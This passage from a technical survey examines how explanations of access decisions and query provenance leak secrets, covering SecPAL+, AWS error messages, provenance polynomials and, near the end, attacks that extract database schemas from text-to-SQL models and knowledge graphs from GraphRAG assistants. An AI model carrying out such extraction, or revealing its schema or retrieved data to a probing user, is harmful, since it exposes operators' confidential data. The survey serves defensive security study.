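Becker adapts two standards from research on information flow in programs to define what such an attacker should not be able to learn from a policy. Both assume an observer who can see part of the policy, perhaps only its public rules, and has a set of probes, each consisting of some credentials and a question. Two policies *look alike* if the observer sees the same statements in both. They are *observationally equivalent* if they look alike and give the same answer to each of the observer's probes.

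- **Non-interference.** A policy A has non-interference if every policy that looks like A is observationally equivalent to A.
- **Opacity.** A property of A is opaque if some policy that is observationally equivalent to A lacks the property. If there is no such policy, the property is detectable.

Non-interference requires that probing add nothing to what the observer can already see. Becker finds this too strict, because useful policies often depend on confidential facts by design. A hospital might let patients read an item in their own records unless it contains confidential information about someone else. The answer to a patient's request then depends on that information, so non-interference fails. Non-interference doesn't measure how much the patient learns, which may be very little if the hospital has several possible grounds for refusing.

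Changing the hospital's policy to meet the standard would make things worse. If the hospital made the other person's information visible to the patient, the dependence would no longer count as a leak, but the patient could read the information directly. The program could instead ignore all confidential statements when it evaluates a patient's request. Becker notes that this is safe in languages where removing statements never adds permissions. But the hospital's rule grants access when something is absent, so a program that ignored the confidential information would open the record.

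With opacity, a designer can check one secret at a time. Opacity is also more general than non-interference, since Becker proves that a policy has non-interference exactly when every property that distinguishes it from some lookalike policy is opaque.

Opacity is closely related to indistinguishability and to Acar and colleagues' positive obfuscation. It applies the condition for positive obfuscation to a single policy, with the answers to all the probes as the view, and it shares the weakness that the alternative may be implausible.

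This flexibility makes opacity hard to check, and no algorithm can decide it for arbitrary properties. For policies in Datalog, Becker gives inference rules that derive what a particular series of probes reveals. He proves that everything they derive is a real leak but leaves open whether they find every leak, so a designer can't yet use them to show that a policy is safe.

### Permission to listen

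The attack on the parking service works because delegation in SecPAL needs the agreement of only one side. Alice agrees to import the service's statement about Bob, but the service doesn't have to agree to export it. In Becker's modified language, SecPAL+, Alice's delegation takes effect only if the service has also stated that Alice "can listen to" the fact that Bob is an agent. Without that statement, she gets the same answer whether or not she includes the delegation.

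Becker proves that a confidential fact then stays opaque under three conditions:

- The attacker cannot query the fact directly.
- None of the attacker's credentials is a statement by the fact's owner that mentions the fact.
- The owner has not given permission to listen to anyone who issued one of the attacker's credentials.

SecPAL+ makes extra work for people who delegate honestly. If A relies on B for some fact, B relies on C, and C relies on D, four statements are enough in SecPAL. SecPAL+ requires three more, because B, C and D must each permit the person before them to listen. Each needs to know only the neighbouring links, but if one forgets to give permission, the program will refuse a request it should have granted.

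An attacker can still learn a little by submitting a credential without conditions. If this turns a refusal into a permit, the attacker knows that the policy did not already contain the credential's statement. Becker considers this mostly harmless, since someone who holds a credential usually has a right to know what is in it.

Other languages give up more flexibility for similar protection. Cassandra, an earlier language, doesn't accept any conditions in submitted credentials, which blocks Alice's attack along with many legitimate uses. In Gurevich and Neeman's DKAL, senders address each message to a particular recipient, and the message cannot depend on what other people have said. Becker calls this a harsh restriction.

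Its successor, DKAL2, allows conditional messages again and relies on the recipient to filter out dangerous ones. Becker shows how this fails in a service that lets Bob decide who can read a file and lets him pass that authority on. Because the delegations aren't known in advance, the service's filter has to accept any message of the form "x can read if y has said so". Doris, one of the people in the delegation chain, sends "Doris can read if Y has said so", where Y is anyone she is curious about. If the service then replies that she can read the file, she learns that Y has said she can. The protection of Y's secret depends on the service's filter in DKAL2, whereas SecPAL+ leaves that protection to the person who issued the fact.

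Becker also tried attaching an audience to every statement but gave up the idea. People writing a policy rarely know yet who will need each statement, so they would probably choose at random.

### Refusals with advice

So far the attacker has seen only permits and refusals. Honest users need more feedback than that, especially when a decision depends on circumstances they can't see. In *Know Why Your Access Was Denied*, Kapadia, Sampemane and Campbell (2004) were, to their knowledge, the first to address how a system can give such feedback while keeping its policy confidential.

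The Know system represents an access-control policy as an ordered binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no tests in a fixed order. Each answer leads to another test or to a final "allow" or "deny". When a request is refused, Know searches for changes that would lead to "allow" and uses cost functions to select which ones to suggest. A second policy, called a meta-policy, specifies which parts of the first policy the feedback may reveal.

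Suppose a company admits technicians to its server room during office hours, or at any hour if the room is above 30 degrees. It also admits anyone on a confidential list of fraud investigators. If the program refuses a technician at midnight, the technician could learn from the feedback that they will be admitted from nine. The meta-policy would keep the list out of the feedback, even if adding the technician's name to it were the easiest way to get them in.

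### Amazon's error messages

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has faced the same trade-off on a much larger scale. Customers hold accounts, which a company can group into an organisation. Several policies may apply to one request. An administrator can attach an identity-based policy to a user, a resource-based policy to a resource such as a message queue, and a service control policy to accounts across the organisation. A user can also start a temporary session with a session policy, which limits what that session may do. AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied error messages* distinguishes explicit denials, in which a policy contains a matching "Deny" statement, from implicit denials, in which no policy contains the "Allow" statement the request needs.

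For some operations, AWS encodes the details of a refusal before sending it to the caller. AWS's *DecodeAuthorizationMessage* explains that these details can contain privileged information the caller should not see. Only someone with a separate permission can have AWS decode them. In the documentation's example, a user named Bob fails to stop a virtual machine. The decoded message shows whether the denial was explicit, who asked for what, and several attributes of the machine, including the name of its environment. Similarly, the clinic's fixed sentence sends the receptionist to the doctor.

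Since then, AWS has put more of the explanation into plain text. In November 2021, it began to name the type of policy responsible for a refusal (AWS, 2021). In its example, a developer sees that a service control policy blocked her, so she knows to contact the central security team, which knows which policies to check.

The storage service S3 began giving reasons later and more cautiously, at first only when the caller and the resource belonged to the same account (AWS, *Amazon S3 adds additional context to HTTP 403 Access Denied error messages*, 2024). AWS then extended this to callers in the same organisation (*Amazon S3 extends additional context for HTTP 403 Access Denied error messages*, 2025). Callers outside the organisation still see only "Access Denied" (AWS, *Troubleshoot access denied (403 Forbidden) errors in Amazon S3*).

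In January 2026, AWS (2026) added the identifier of the policy behind an explicit denial, so that an administrator no longer has to search through every policy of the same type. AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs*, a blog post from March 2026, sets out three design principles:

1. AWS includes the identifier only if the request comes from the same account or organisation as the policy.
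2. The message contains the identifier but not the policy's text, which a user still needs permission to read.
3. The change affects only the message, and AWS grants and refuses the same requests as before.

The first principle limits who learns something, and the second limits how much they learn. The third ensures that nobody gains access, but it does not affect what the reason reveals, as Ann's trace showed.

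A policy's identifier can itself reveal information. If a customer creates a policy and saves it under a name, the identifier includes that name, so an administrator who calls a policy "DenyS3GetObjectIdentity" reveals its content to everyone it blocks. The identifier of a service control policy includes the number of the account that manages the organisation. These disclosures matter little within one company, which is a good argument for the first principle.

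S3 began to show policy identifiers in its refusal messages on 13 August 2026. Classmethod's *I Checked the Conditions Under Which the Policy ARN Is Displayed* (2026), published the next day, reports tests in which different types of policy blocked the same kind of request. S3 showed the identifier for five types of policy, but only when the policy was saved as a separate document. For rules written directly into a user's role, a session or a storage bucket, S3 gave only the policy type. None of the messages showed which statement within a policy had matched.

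Classmethod also made a file public and then blocked it with an organisation-wide policy. A caller inside the organisation saw the policy's identifier, while a caller without credentials saw only "Access Denied". A stranger can still tell from that reply that a private bucket exists, because S3 returns a different error for a bucket that doesn't exist.

### A caller who forbids itself everything

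*Don't expose yourself in public* (Grzelak, 2026) describes a way to use the reasons AWS gives for refusing requests to learn about other customers' policies. Grzelak writes for Plerion, which sells cloud-security software, and credits the idea to Sam Cox.

The caller starts a session with a policy that denies everything, then requests a resource in somebody else's account. AWS must refuse, so the decision itself reveals nothing, but the reason given for it varies.

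| Reason that AWS gives | What the caller infers |
|---|---|
| The caller's own session policy denies the request | The resource's policy would have let the caller in |
| The resource's policy denies the request | The resource's policy keeps the caller out |
| No identity-based policy allows the request | The resource is not open to the caller, or does not exist |

Alice, at the car park, and the AWS caller each add a rule of their own to someone else's decision and observe the result. Alice's rule makes the decision depend on the secret, so she can learn the secret from the decision alone. The AWS caller learns it from the explanation, because their rule fixes the decision in advance.

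Like Alice's first permit, the AWS caller's result is less conclusive than it seems. AWS's documentation warns that when several types of policy deny a request, the message includes only one of them, but the documentation doesn't specify which. It also states that a request to another account needs permission from the caller's own identity-based policies, and the setup Grzelak describes grants none. By those rules, more than one policy blocked even the request to the public queue in his example. The inference therefore rests on the different messages Grzelak observed for a public and a private queue, and AWS could change this behaviour without contradicting its documentation. Chidambaram's *Detect Public Resource Exposure via Session Policy Error Messages* describes the same technique and calls it an observed heuristic, not a formal guarantee. Calling the queue "public" is also an interpretation,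 because the message suggests only that the policy would admit this particular caller. However, a policy that admits an unrelated stranger probably admits everyone.

Grzelak writes that this became possible in late January 2026, when AWS introduced the clause that gives the reason, but AWS's announcements don't support that date. AWS began adding the policy type to these messages in 2021, and it listed session policies and resource-based policies among the types that update would cover. In January 2026, it added the policy's identifier, which the inference doesn't need. The technique may therefore have worked on some services well before Grzelak described it.

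The dates also explain how the leak can coexist with AWS's first design principle, which restricts identifiers to the same account or organisation. The principle doesn't cover the policy type, the older part of the message, which in Grzelak's tests was visible from another customer's account. S3 withholds both the identifiers and the policy type from outsiders, and Grzelak and Chidambaram note that the technique fails there.

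A stranger can also find out that a queue is open to everyone by trying to use it, and Grzelak had already published a more laborious method that relied on deliberately malformed requests. The new method is safer for the caller because the session can never succeed at anything. The caller can check, without deleting a resource, whether everyone is allowed to delete it. Grzelak adds that the attempt appears only in the caller's logs, so the owner doesn't see it. The method is equally useful to attackers and to companies checking their own resources for mistakes.

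AWS checks the policies that customers write for their own resources and rejects any that name a user or role that doesn't exist. Unit 42, a security research group, pointed out that anyone can use this check to find users in another company's account, by writing policies that name possible users and seeing which ones AWS accepts.

AWS does not seem to have announced a fix for the leak through session policies or replied publicly to Grzelak. One remedy, which S3 already uses, is to give outsiders no reason for a refusal. AWS could also follow the idea of non-interference and, whenever the caller's own session policy denies a request, always give that as the reason, whatever the resource's policy contains. The message would then depend only on a rule that the caller wrote. Honest callers would lose little, because they have to remove their own restriction anyway before the request can succeed.

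### What honest users gain

Withholding the reason for a refusal also creates security risks. Xu et al. (2017) studied how system administrators deal with complaints that a program has refused access. Many of the dangerous settings they found arose because administrators loosened permissions by trial and error until the complaint went away, often granting too much. Xu et al. consider inadequate feedback a fundamental reason for this. An administrator who can't see why a queue refuses a colleague may open it to everyone, which is the kind of mistake Grzelak's method finds.

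AWS presents its identifiers as a remedy for this guesswork, but its posts describe the time saved without measuring it. *EXTree* (Chowdary and Sural, 2026) reports some figures. Its program handles policies whose rules refer to attributes, such as a user's role and department or a document's sensitivity. It arranges the rules as a tree in which each node tests one attribute. When a request fails at a node, the program searches neighbouring branches for a combination of attributes that the policy would allow. It scores each combination by adding up how hard the required changes would be, and by default it treats a user's attributes as easier to change than the resource's.

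In their example, the program refuses a human resources manager with medium clearance. The designer assigns a cost to each possible change, and the change with the lowest cost is a move to the finance department, at 50. If the policy's owner marks the department condition as hidden, the program instead suggests lowering the manager's clearance, at a cost of 70. A manager could not make either change quickly.

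Chowdary and Sural tested the program on two artificial datasets and a small healthcare one with 21 users and six rules. When the attributes hardest to change were placed near the root of the tree, it found a suggestion for an average of 98 percent of refused requests across the three datasets, and took about a millisecond. With a tree built the usual way, which puts the most informative test first, it found suggestions for 60 percent. On the artificial datasets, an average suggestion required the user to change nearly four attributes, which few people could do. In the healthcare dataset the average was 1.4. No people took part in the tests, so the results don't show whether users benefit from the suggestions.

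They also compare EXTree with Know, and say both give useful feedback and control over what that feedback discloses. They argue that Know scales badly because it reasons over the whole policy, while EXTree searches only near the point of refusal. This is plausible, but they did not test the two side by side.

Their most relevant experiment measures how much secrecy reduces feedback. They hid an increasing share of the policy's conditions in one of the artificial datasets and counted how many refused requests still received a suggestion.

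| Share of conditions visible | Refused requests with a suggestion |
|---|---|
| 80–100% | 100% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 60% | 59% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 30% or less | 0% |

The owner of this policy could hide a fifth of its conditions and still give everyone a suggestion, although the suggestions took somewhat more effort to follow. When more conditions were hidden, feedback disappeared quickly, because a single hidden condition rules out every suggestion that includes it. Some conditions in a real policy are more sensitive than others, so an owner who hid only the most sensitive few might do better than these averages, or worse if those few appear in most of the rules.

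The experiment doesn't measure what the remaining suggestions reveal. Each one confirms a combination of attributes that the policy accepts, so colleagues who compare their refusals could reconstruct much of the policy's visible part. In this dataset, every refused request has a suggestion when nothing is hidden, so a user who knows this and receives none can infer that a hidden condition is blocking access. The receptionist at the clinic could draw a similar conclusion from an unexplained refusal.

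## Query provenance that exposes a company's selection criteria

A database query is also a kind of rule, because it lists conditions and the database returns whatever meets them. Companies use queries to choose who gets an offer or an advertisement, and they may have to explain a choice while keeping the conditions a trade secret. *On Optimizing the Trade-off between Privacy and Utility in Data Provenance* (Deutch, Frankenthal and colleagues, 2021) studies this conflict using the example of an advertiser whose query selects people who like dancing and music. James and Brenda both see the advertisement and ask why. The advertiser tells each of them which database rows led to their selection, but doesn't reveal the query. They then compare their explanations.

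### Explanations as polynomials

Each explanation is a provenance polynomial, an expression built from the identifiers of database rows. James's is p1·h1·i1 and Brenda's is p2·h2·i2, where p, h and i stand for rows in tables of people, hobbies and interests. Multiplication means that the query used the rows together. If James had qualified in a second way, a plus sign would join a second product to the first. In general, the polynomial for a result t is

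prov(t) = Σ (over all derivations of t) Π (over all rows used in the derivation) row identifier,

so a row that a derivation uses twice appears squared.

*Query By Provenance* (Deutch and Gilad, 2016) gives the example of a traveller planning a route through South America. A trip from Argentina to Brazil has the polynomial f·e·c·a + a²·c·b, in which each letter stands for a border crossing. The two terms represent two suitable routes, and a² shows that the second crosses from Argentina into Brazil twice. A coarser form called why-provenance drops the exponents, so it lists the crossings without showing that one is repeated.

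At the clinic, the polynomial for Ann's refusal is F1·F2. If she were also pregnant and F3 recorded this, the polynomial would be F1·F2 + F3. Like lineage, a polynomial leaves out the rules, so an advertiser might expect it to hide the query.

### Working back to the query

Suppose the explanations show what the rows contain, as in this simplified version of the advertiser's database.

| Table | James's row | Brenda's row |
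|---|---|---|
| People | p1: person 1, James | p2: person 2, Brenda |
| Hobbies | h1: person 1, dancing | h2: person 2, dancing |
| Interests | i1: person 1, music | i2: person 2, music |

James and Brenda can reconstruct the query in three steps.

1. Both products contain one row from each table, so the query has three parts, one per table.
2. All of James's rows contain the number 1 and all of Brenda's contain the number 2, so the query links the tables by person.
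3. Both hobby rows contain "dancing" and both interest rows contain "music", so these are probably conditions. The names differ, so the query doesn't require a particular name.

James could not have done this alone. His own explanation fits a query for people called James just as well, and it took Brenda's explanation to rule that query out.

The recovered query is still a guess, because a query for people with any hobby and any interest would have produced the same two explanations. Methods for recovering queries therefore give priority to *inclusion-minimal* queries, meaning those for which no other query that fits the explanations always returns a strictly smaller set of results. These methods may also require a query to be *connected*, meaning that shared values link all its parts.

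Deutch and Gilad developed their method to help people who can't write queries. A user gives a few examples of the desired results and picks the rows that explain each one, and the program infers the query. In a study, 15 users working with a film database managed to give explained examples in 111 of 120 tasks, with at most four examples per task. The program inferred the intended query in 98 of those 111 tasks. In the other 13, its query was too narrow, for instance because every actor the user had named was male.

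Another of their experiments was closer to an attack. They ran eleven complex queries, six of them adapted from TPC-H, a standard benchmark of business questions, and gave the program random samples of the results, each with its polynomial. For ten of the queries, between 2 and 19 of these explained results were enough to recover the exact query, even in the worst of three runs. The eleventh took 234, because nearly all of its results happened to satisfy a condition that wasn't in the query. A competitor who only wants to reach the same customers would need fewer, since a query inferred from five explained results almost always returned more than 90 percent of the right results and no wrong ones.

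Publishing less detail did little to hide the query. When Deutch and Gilad switched to why-provenance, one query needed 13 examples instead of 11, and the others needed as many as before. In *Towards Inferring Queries from Simple and Partial Provenance Examples*, Gilad and Moskovitch (2020) also leave out rows that only link two tables. If an explanation contains an author and a paper but not the row that connects them, their program uses the schema to find the gap and looks up the missing row in the database. James does not have access to the database, but an employee or business partner might.

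An attacker may not need explanations to infer a query. *Example-Driven Query Intent Discovery* (Fariha and Meliou, 2019) presents SQuID, a program that infers a query from examples of its results and a database, which it uses to calculate how common each property is. Given Eddie Murphy, Jim Carrey and Robin Williams, SQuID finds that all three are male, are American and have appeared in more than 40 comedies. Only the third property is rare in the film database, so SQuID infers that the user wants actors with many comedies. It was accurate on most of its benchmark queries after about five examples. An advertiser that withholds every explanation may therefore still reveal its criteria to someone who knows several recipients and has similar data about them. *Xpose* (2025) is a more recent example of research on extracting hidden queries.

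### Replacing rows with broader labels

As a defence, Deutch and colleagues propose making the explanations vaguer. The designer arranges the rows in an abstraction tree, with individual rows as the leaves and broader labels above them. An explanation can then replace a row with a label such as "Facebook", the row's source. The reader knows only that the original row is one of the leaves under that label.

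Privacy is measured by the number of connected, inclusion-minimal queries that still fit the explanations. Loss of information is measured by entropy, the uncertainty about which original rows the labels replaced. If N possible originals are equally likely, the entropy is log N.

To see how the two measures interact, suppose James and Brenda also like gardening, and that the advertiser got all four hobby rows from Facebook. The label "Facebook" then has four leaves:

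- h1: James, dancing
- h2: Brenda, dancing
- h3: James, gardening
- h4: Brenda, gardening

If the advertiser replaces both h1 and h2 with "Facebook", the explanations become p1·Facebook·i1 and p2·Facebook·i2. Each "Facebook" label could stand for any of four rows, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 possible originals. The loss is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, or 2.77 with natural logarithms. Losses are comparable only if they use the same base, but the base doesn't affect which abstraction loses least.

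Only four of the 16 originals lead to a connected query, because a row about Brenda's hobby has nothing in common with James's other rows. James's label must therefore stand for h1 or h3, and Brenda's for h2 or h4. These four combinations lead to three queries: dancing and music, gardening and music, and any hobby and music. The last is not inclusion-minimal because the other two are narrower, so the privacy count is 2.

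| Rows replaced | Possible originals | Loss | Privacy count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 bits | 1 |
| h1 only | 4 | 2 bits | 1 |
| h1 and h2 | 16 | 4 bits | 2 |

The middle row of the table shows why the advertiser has to consider the explanations together. If it changes only James's explanation, Brenda's still contains "dancing". The label then fits either dancing or any hobby, and only dancing is inclusion-minimal. The change therefore gives James a worse explanation without making the query any safer.

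The loss measure can also overstate how much information an honest reader loses. James and Brenda each know that their own explanation is about them. Together they can narrow the 16 possible originals to 4, so their real uncertainty is 2 bits.

The advertiser must find the abstraction that loses the least information while leaving enough queries that fit. Deutch and colleagues prove that this is intractable in general. The number of abstractions grows exponentially with the number of rows. If each of ten rows can stay as it is or move up one or two levels in the tree, the advertiser has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 options and may have to work out which queries fit each one. Their greedy heuristics use the structure of the provenance to avoid searching most of these options. They tested the approach on TPC-H and on IMDB film data and found it effective. *PITA*, by Deutch, Frankenthal and colleagues, describes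 a demonstration system that releases provenance while hiding properties of the query.

### When one query is far more likely

Having several fitting queries protects the advertiser only if the reader finds them about equally plausible. If the advertisement is for a dance school, James is unlikely to suspect that the advertiser was looking for gardeners. If he considers dancing nine times as likely as gardening, he gives the true query a probability of 90 percent, although the privacy count, the number of fitting queries, is still 2. The count would also be 2 if the advertisement were for garden tools, but the abstraction would then mislead him.

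Cheney and Perera objected to obfuscation because a million candidate images protect little if they are nearly identical. Here the alternatives differ from one another, but one is much more believable than the rest.

SQuID shows how a program can exploit this. In one example, Fariha and Meliou give it the names of two computer scientists who work on data management. One candidate query returns all academics and another returns only those in data management. In their small table, two academics drawn at random from the broader query's results would both have an interest in data management with a probability of (3/7)², or about 0.18. For the narrower query, the probability is 1. If both queries were equally likely beforehand and no others are possible, Bayes' rule gives the narrower one a probability of 1 / (1 + (3/7)²), or about 84 percent.

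The privacy count would exclude the broader query in that example because it isn't inclusion-minimal. But an attacker who knows what the company sells, or has similar customer data, can use the same reasoning to assign a probability to each query that the count includes and choose the most likely one.

The count does have an advantage over a probability, because the advertiser doesn't have to guess what James believes. The simple confidentiality model for ontologies has the same advantage and a similar weakness. Blaustein and colleagues' system, which Cheney and Perera's survey covers, instead measures how hard it is to infer a hidden link in a provenance record, given a user-supplied model of the attacker. An advertiser could likewise estimate the probability of each fitting query and accept an abstraction only if none exceeds, say, 50 percent. It could also build the tree so that the alternatives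 suit the product, for example by grouping dancing with fitness instead of gardening. No later work seems to have tested such a change to the 2021 measure.

Companies also record provenance for programs that are themselves secret. *Toward Standardized Quantum Provenance* (2026), which proposes a common record format for quantum computing services, warns that submitted programs can contain proprietary algorithms. Its prototype masks fields that contain credentials and keeps the provider's original records separate. This protects access to the account, but a reader can still learn about a proprietary algorithm from a program left in the record. The paper leaves a full threat analysis to future work.

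### The people whose rows serve as evidence

Provenance can also expose personal data. A *witness* for a result is a set of database rows that is enough to produce it, and those rows may be about people. James's witness contains only rows about himself, but if the advertiser had selected him because his friends like dancing, it would contain rows about them.

*Privacy Aspects of Provenance Queries* (Auge, Scharlau and Heuer, 2021) describes a university whose administrators may see each student's average grade but not the individual grades. The form of provenance supplied with the average determines how much the administrators can reconstruct of the individual grades.

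- **Where-provenance**, in the form that contains only the names of the source tables, generally reveals too little to endanger anyone's privacy.
- **Why-provenance** also reveals how many grades went into the average. If a student got the same grade every time, each grade equals the average, but the administrators don't know that this is such a case.
- **How-provenance**, which uses polynomials, can reveal every grade, although not which module it was for.

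Auge and colleagues suggest replacing exact grades with ranges, so that 1.0 and 1.3 both become "A". This resembles an abstraction tree, but protecting the query requires different labels from protecting people. The explanation p1·Facebook·i1 makes the query harder to infer, yet it still identifies James and his interest in music. An advertiser could also hide James's name and number but still reveal that it selects people who like dancing.

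Removing the rows that support a sensitive conclusion may not be enough either. *GraphProfiler* (2026) uses a language model to infer sensitive attributes from a person's files and cites the files that support each inference. Deleting the cited files does not always prevent the inference, because a long history may contain other clues to the same attribute.

An auditor, however, may need the witnesses to remain available. *Proof-of-Retention* (MacMillan and Krishnan, 2026) describes a marketing firm that buys data about people who have supposedly consented. The firm records where each row came from, but the seller later deletes some users and renumbers others, so the record no longer leads to the evidence of consent.

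MacMillan and Krishnan propose that seller and buyer agree to keep the relevant rows, and that an auditor check this without seeing them:

1. A trusted broker transfers the data and combines the rows that must be kept with several random numbers.
2. It calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for each combination and stores the hashes.
3. Later, the auditor sends one of the random numbers to the company, which must calculate the matching hash from its own copy of the rows.

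A company that has deleted or changed the rows can't produce the right answer. The auditor doesn't see the data, but the broker handles it during the transfer. The method also doesn't limit retention to the smallest possible witness. By definition, a witness can include unnecessary rows or even the whole database, so a careless contract could require companies to keep far more personal data than the audit needs. MacMillan and Krishnan have designed the system but not built or tested it.

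### Cutting a trace without making it misleading

Acar and colleagues propose two ways of slicing a trace, or choosing which parts of it to keep, to meet their standards of disclosure and positive obfuscation. Disclosure slicing starts from the part of the result that the reader wants explained and keeps enough of the trace to reproduce it. Obfuscation slicing starts from the secret inputs and replaces whatever depends on them with holes.

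Disclosure and obfuscation can conflict even in a short program. Acar and colleagues give an example that returns (y, y) or (z, w) depending on a secret x. If Alice wants to know where the two numbers came from, a disclosure slice has to show which branch ran, but an obfuscation slice has to remove that information because it depends on x. At the clinic, a disclosure slice of Ann's refusal would contain her prescription, and an obfuscation slice that protected the prescription would also have to remove the steps that follow from it.

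Acar and colleagues prove both algorithms correct for a small programming language. They had to reformulate the disclosure slicing algorithm after finding a flaw in their earlier proof. They also show that there may be no single smallest disclosure slice, just as a refusal can have more than one justification. They don't recommend storing such detailed traces in practical systems, because doing so could take too many resources.

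Most practical tools instead edit a graph whose arrows show which steps and data a result depends on. Cheney and Perera examined seven such systems and found that the edits can make the graph wrong. Suppose an advertiser uses hobbies to choose its audience and postcodes to set its prices. If it merges both steps into one called "processing", postcodes will seem to have influenced the choice of audience. Merging preserves every real dependency but can add false ones. Deleting a step or an arrow can make a result seem independent of something that influenced it.

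Some of the systems try to repair the damage. Blaustein and colleagues' system can add a substitute arrow where a deletion has broken an indirect connection. ProPub, which expresses its policies as logical rules, lets an owner forbid false dependencies and checks whether this conflicts with what the owner wants to hide or show. If so, it drops or corrects some requirements and reports which ones it did not meet. It was the only one of the seven to detect such conflicts automatically. Few of the systems offered formal guarantees about what they hid, and Cheney and Perera judged the methods "immature".

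Even an accurate graph can reveal what its editor removed. Gehani, Ahmad and Irshad (2021), in *Practical Provenance Privacy Protection*, describe a health report that someone renames "Patient_42" before sharing it. The provenance software masks the new file's size, date and owner, but the entry for the old file still shows all three, including the owner's name, Alice. Renaming a file always leaves the same pattern in the graph, so anyone who recognises it can fill in the masked values from the old entry.

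Gehani and colleagues' software can mask related fields together, such as a sensitive username and the part of a file path that contains it. They acknowledge that masked graphs remain vulnerable to re-identification. As an alternative, the software can encrypt sensitive fields so that only readers with the right key can see them, but the owner must trust those readers in advance. They are also adding support for statistics with random noise, which protect privacy better but can't show how a particular result came about.

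Marking omissions is more honest than hiding them, but the marks can leak information in the same way as a censor's refusal to answer. The program in *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper on the stored memories of AI agents, therefore returns "unknown" instead of "withheld" whenever the policy requires the two to look the same. This makes the program's account of its own records less truthful.

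## Generated database queries that expose the schema

Text-to-SQL systems let people question a database in plain English. A language model receives the user's question and a description of the schema, then writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The database runs the query and returns the result. These products often display the query, even to users who are allowed to see only part of the database, whereas an advertiser that explains its choices with database rows can keep its query secret.

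*Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities* (Klisura and Rios, 2024) explains that companies show users the generated query so that users can check it, see how the system reached its answer and learn to write such code themselves. The query is thus the system's explanation. It can run only if it names the right tables and columns, so a correct explanation always contains part of the schema.

Suppose a student asks a university's assistant which courses each student is enrolled in, and the assistant displays this query:

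```
SELECT students.name, courses.course_name
FROM students
JOIN enrollments ON students.student_id = enrollments.student_id
JOIN courses ON enrollments.course_id = courses.course_id;
```

The question mentioned students and courses, but the query also reveals a third table, "enrollments". The query contains six columns and shows which are the keys that join the tables. The student can now ask who teaches each course or what grade each person received, and collect more table and column names from the queries those questions generate. These names appear on the screen even if the database refuses to run a query.

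### Rebuilding a schema from nothing

Klisura and Rios automated this kind of enumeration. Their attacker starts with no knowledge of the database and no direct access to it, and sees only what the text-to-SQL model writes. The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker sends 50 inputs. Some are random characters and others are questions about the database's structure.
2. A second language model, GPT-4, reads the replies, lists the tables, columns and data types it finds, and guesses what else such a database would contain. From a table of students, for example, it might infer tables of courses and grades.
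3. GPT-4 writes 30 questions based on this first estimate, and the attacker sends them to the text-to-SQL model.
4. GPT-4 assembles a schema from all the replies.

Klisura and Rios tested the attack on databases from two public benchmarks, Spider (200 databases averaging 5.1 tables) and BIRD (95 databases averaging 7.4). They attacked six models, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 were general models that received the schema in their prompts. T5-Large, SQLCoder and a version of Code Llama had extra training (fine-tuning) for text-to-SQL.

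The F1 score measures how well the result matches the real schema. It combines precision P, the share of reported names that are correct, with recall R, the share of real names that the attacker found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the university database has five tables and the attacker reports four, three of them correctly, then precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5 and F1 is about .67. A column counts as correct only if the attacker assigns it to the right table, and a data type only if the table and column are also right.

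| Attacked model | Spider: tables, plain request | Spider: tables, full attack | Spider: columns | Spider: types | BIRD: tables | BIRD: columns | BIRD: types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .47 | .97 | .86 | .70 | .94 | .35 | .24 |
| Llama 2 | .53 | .98 | .88 | .72 | .97 | .41 | .31 |
| Llama 3 | .40 | .85 | .74 | .62 | .77 | .29 | .24 |
| Code Llama | .42 | .99 | .96 | .90 | .98 | .50 | .47 |
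| SQLCoder | .40 | .78 | .71 | .56 | .74 | .34 | .24 |
| T5-Large | .29 | .75 | .37 | .31 | .60 | .14 | .11 |

The "plain request" column shows the results when the attacker simply asked for the schema. The other columns show the full attack, which was much better at finding tables with every model. The paper's abstract reports maximum table scores of .99 for generative models and .78 for fine-tuned ones. Those figures count Code Llama as generative, although the main text lists it as fine-tuned.

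The column scores on BIRD are much lower, partly because the attacker sent so few inputs. With GPT-4, raising the number of first-stage inputs from 50 to 300 increased the column score from .35 to .60. Klisura and Rios point out that real databases can have hundreds or thousands of tables, so reconstructing one completely would probably take far more inputs.

In another test, the attacker sent only random characters. This still gave a table score of .96 on Spider with Code Llama and .65 with GPT-4. The models tended to write a query whatever the input, and filled it with names from the schema.

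Because the models might have seen Spider and BIRD in training, Klisura and Rios also created 100 new databases. The table score was above .99 for both GPT-4 and Code Llama. However, they used GPT-4 both to write the new schemas and to do the attacker's guessing, so the high score may partly reflect good guesses about typical databases.

As a defence, they told the general models to reply "N/A" to gibberish, to questions that didn't fit the schema and to requests for the schema itself. With GPT-4 on Spider, this cut the score for the plain request from .47 to .04 and the score for random characters from .65 to .01. The full attack still scored .77 with GPT-4, .80 with Llama 3 and .90 with Llama 2, probably because its third stage includes ordinary questions that the product is meant to answer, such as which courses students take.

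No later study seems to have repeated the attack on newer models. A newer model might follow the instruction more reliably, but it would also write more accurate queries, which contain the schema's real names.

### Extracting a knowledge graph from an assistant

Language models also answer questions from knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples of two entities and the relation between them. Xu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning based on symbolic and parametric knowledge bases*, give the example (Microsoft, located within, Washington State). In retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up material relevant to a question and adds it to the model's prompt. Microsoft's GraphRAG and a similar system, LightRAG, use a language model to turn documents into a knowledge graph, then retrieve the part relevant to each question.

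A list of the entities and relations such an assistant retrieved is a kind of explanation trace. Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested what an attacker could learn by asking for that list. They built graphs from 5,000 Enron emails and 5,000 conversations between doctors and patients, and sent 250 queries in each setting. For comparison, they also attacked a system that retrieved plain text.

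When the queries targeted particular information, such as phone numbers or diseases, the two graph systems revealed 26 to 74 percent of the entities and 28 to 74 percent of the relations they had retrieved, depending on the model and the data. The plain-text system revealed 7 to 24 percent of entities and 3 to 14 percent of relations. Part of this gap may exist because the attack targeted entities and relations, which only the graph systems store as such. The graph systems mostly repeated descriptions that a language model had written while building the graph, and rarely repeated the original documents word for word.

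These percentages are shares of what the system retrieved for each query, not of the whole graph. In the targeted attack on the medical data, the attacker had collected about 5 percent of the graph's entities after 50 queries and more than 27 percent after 250.

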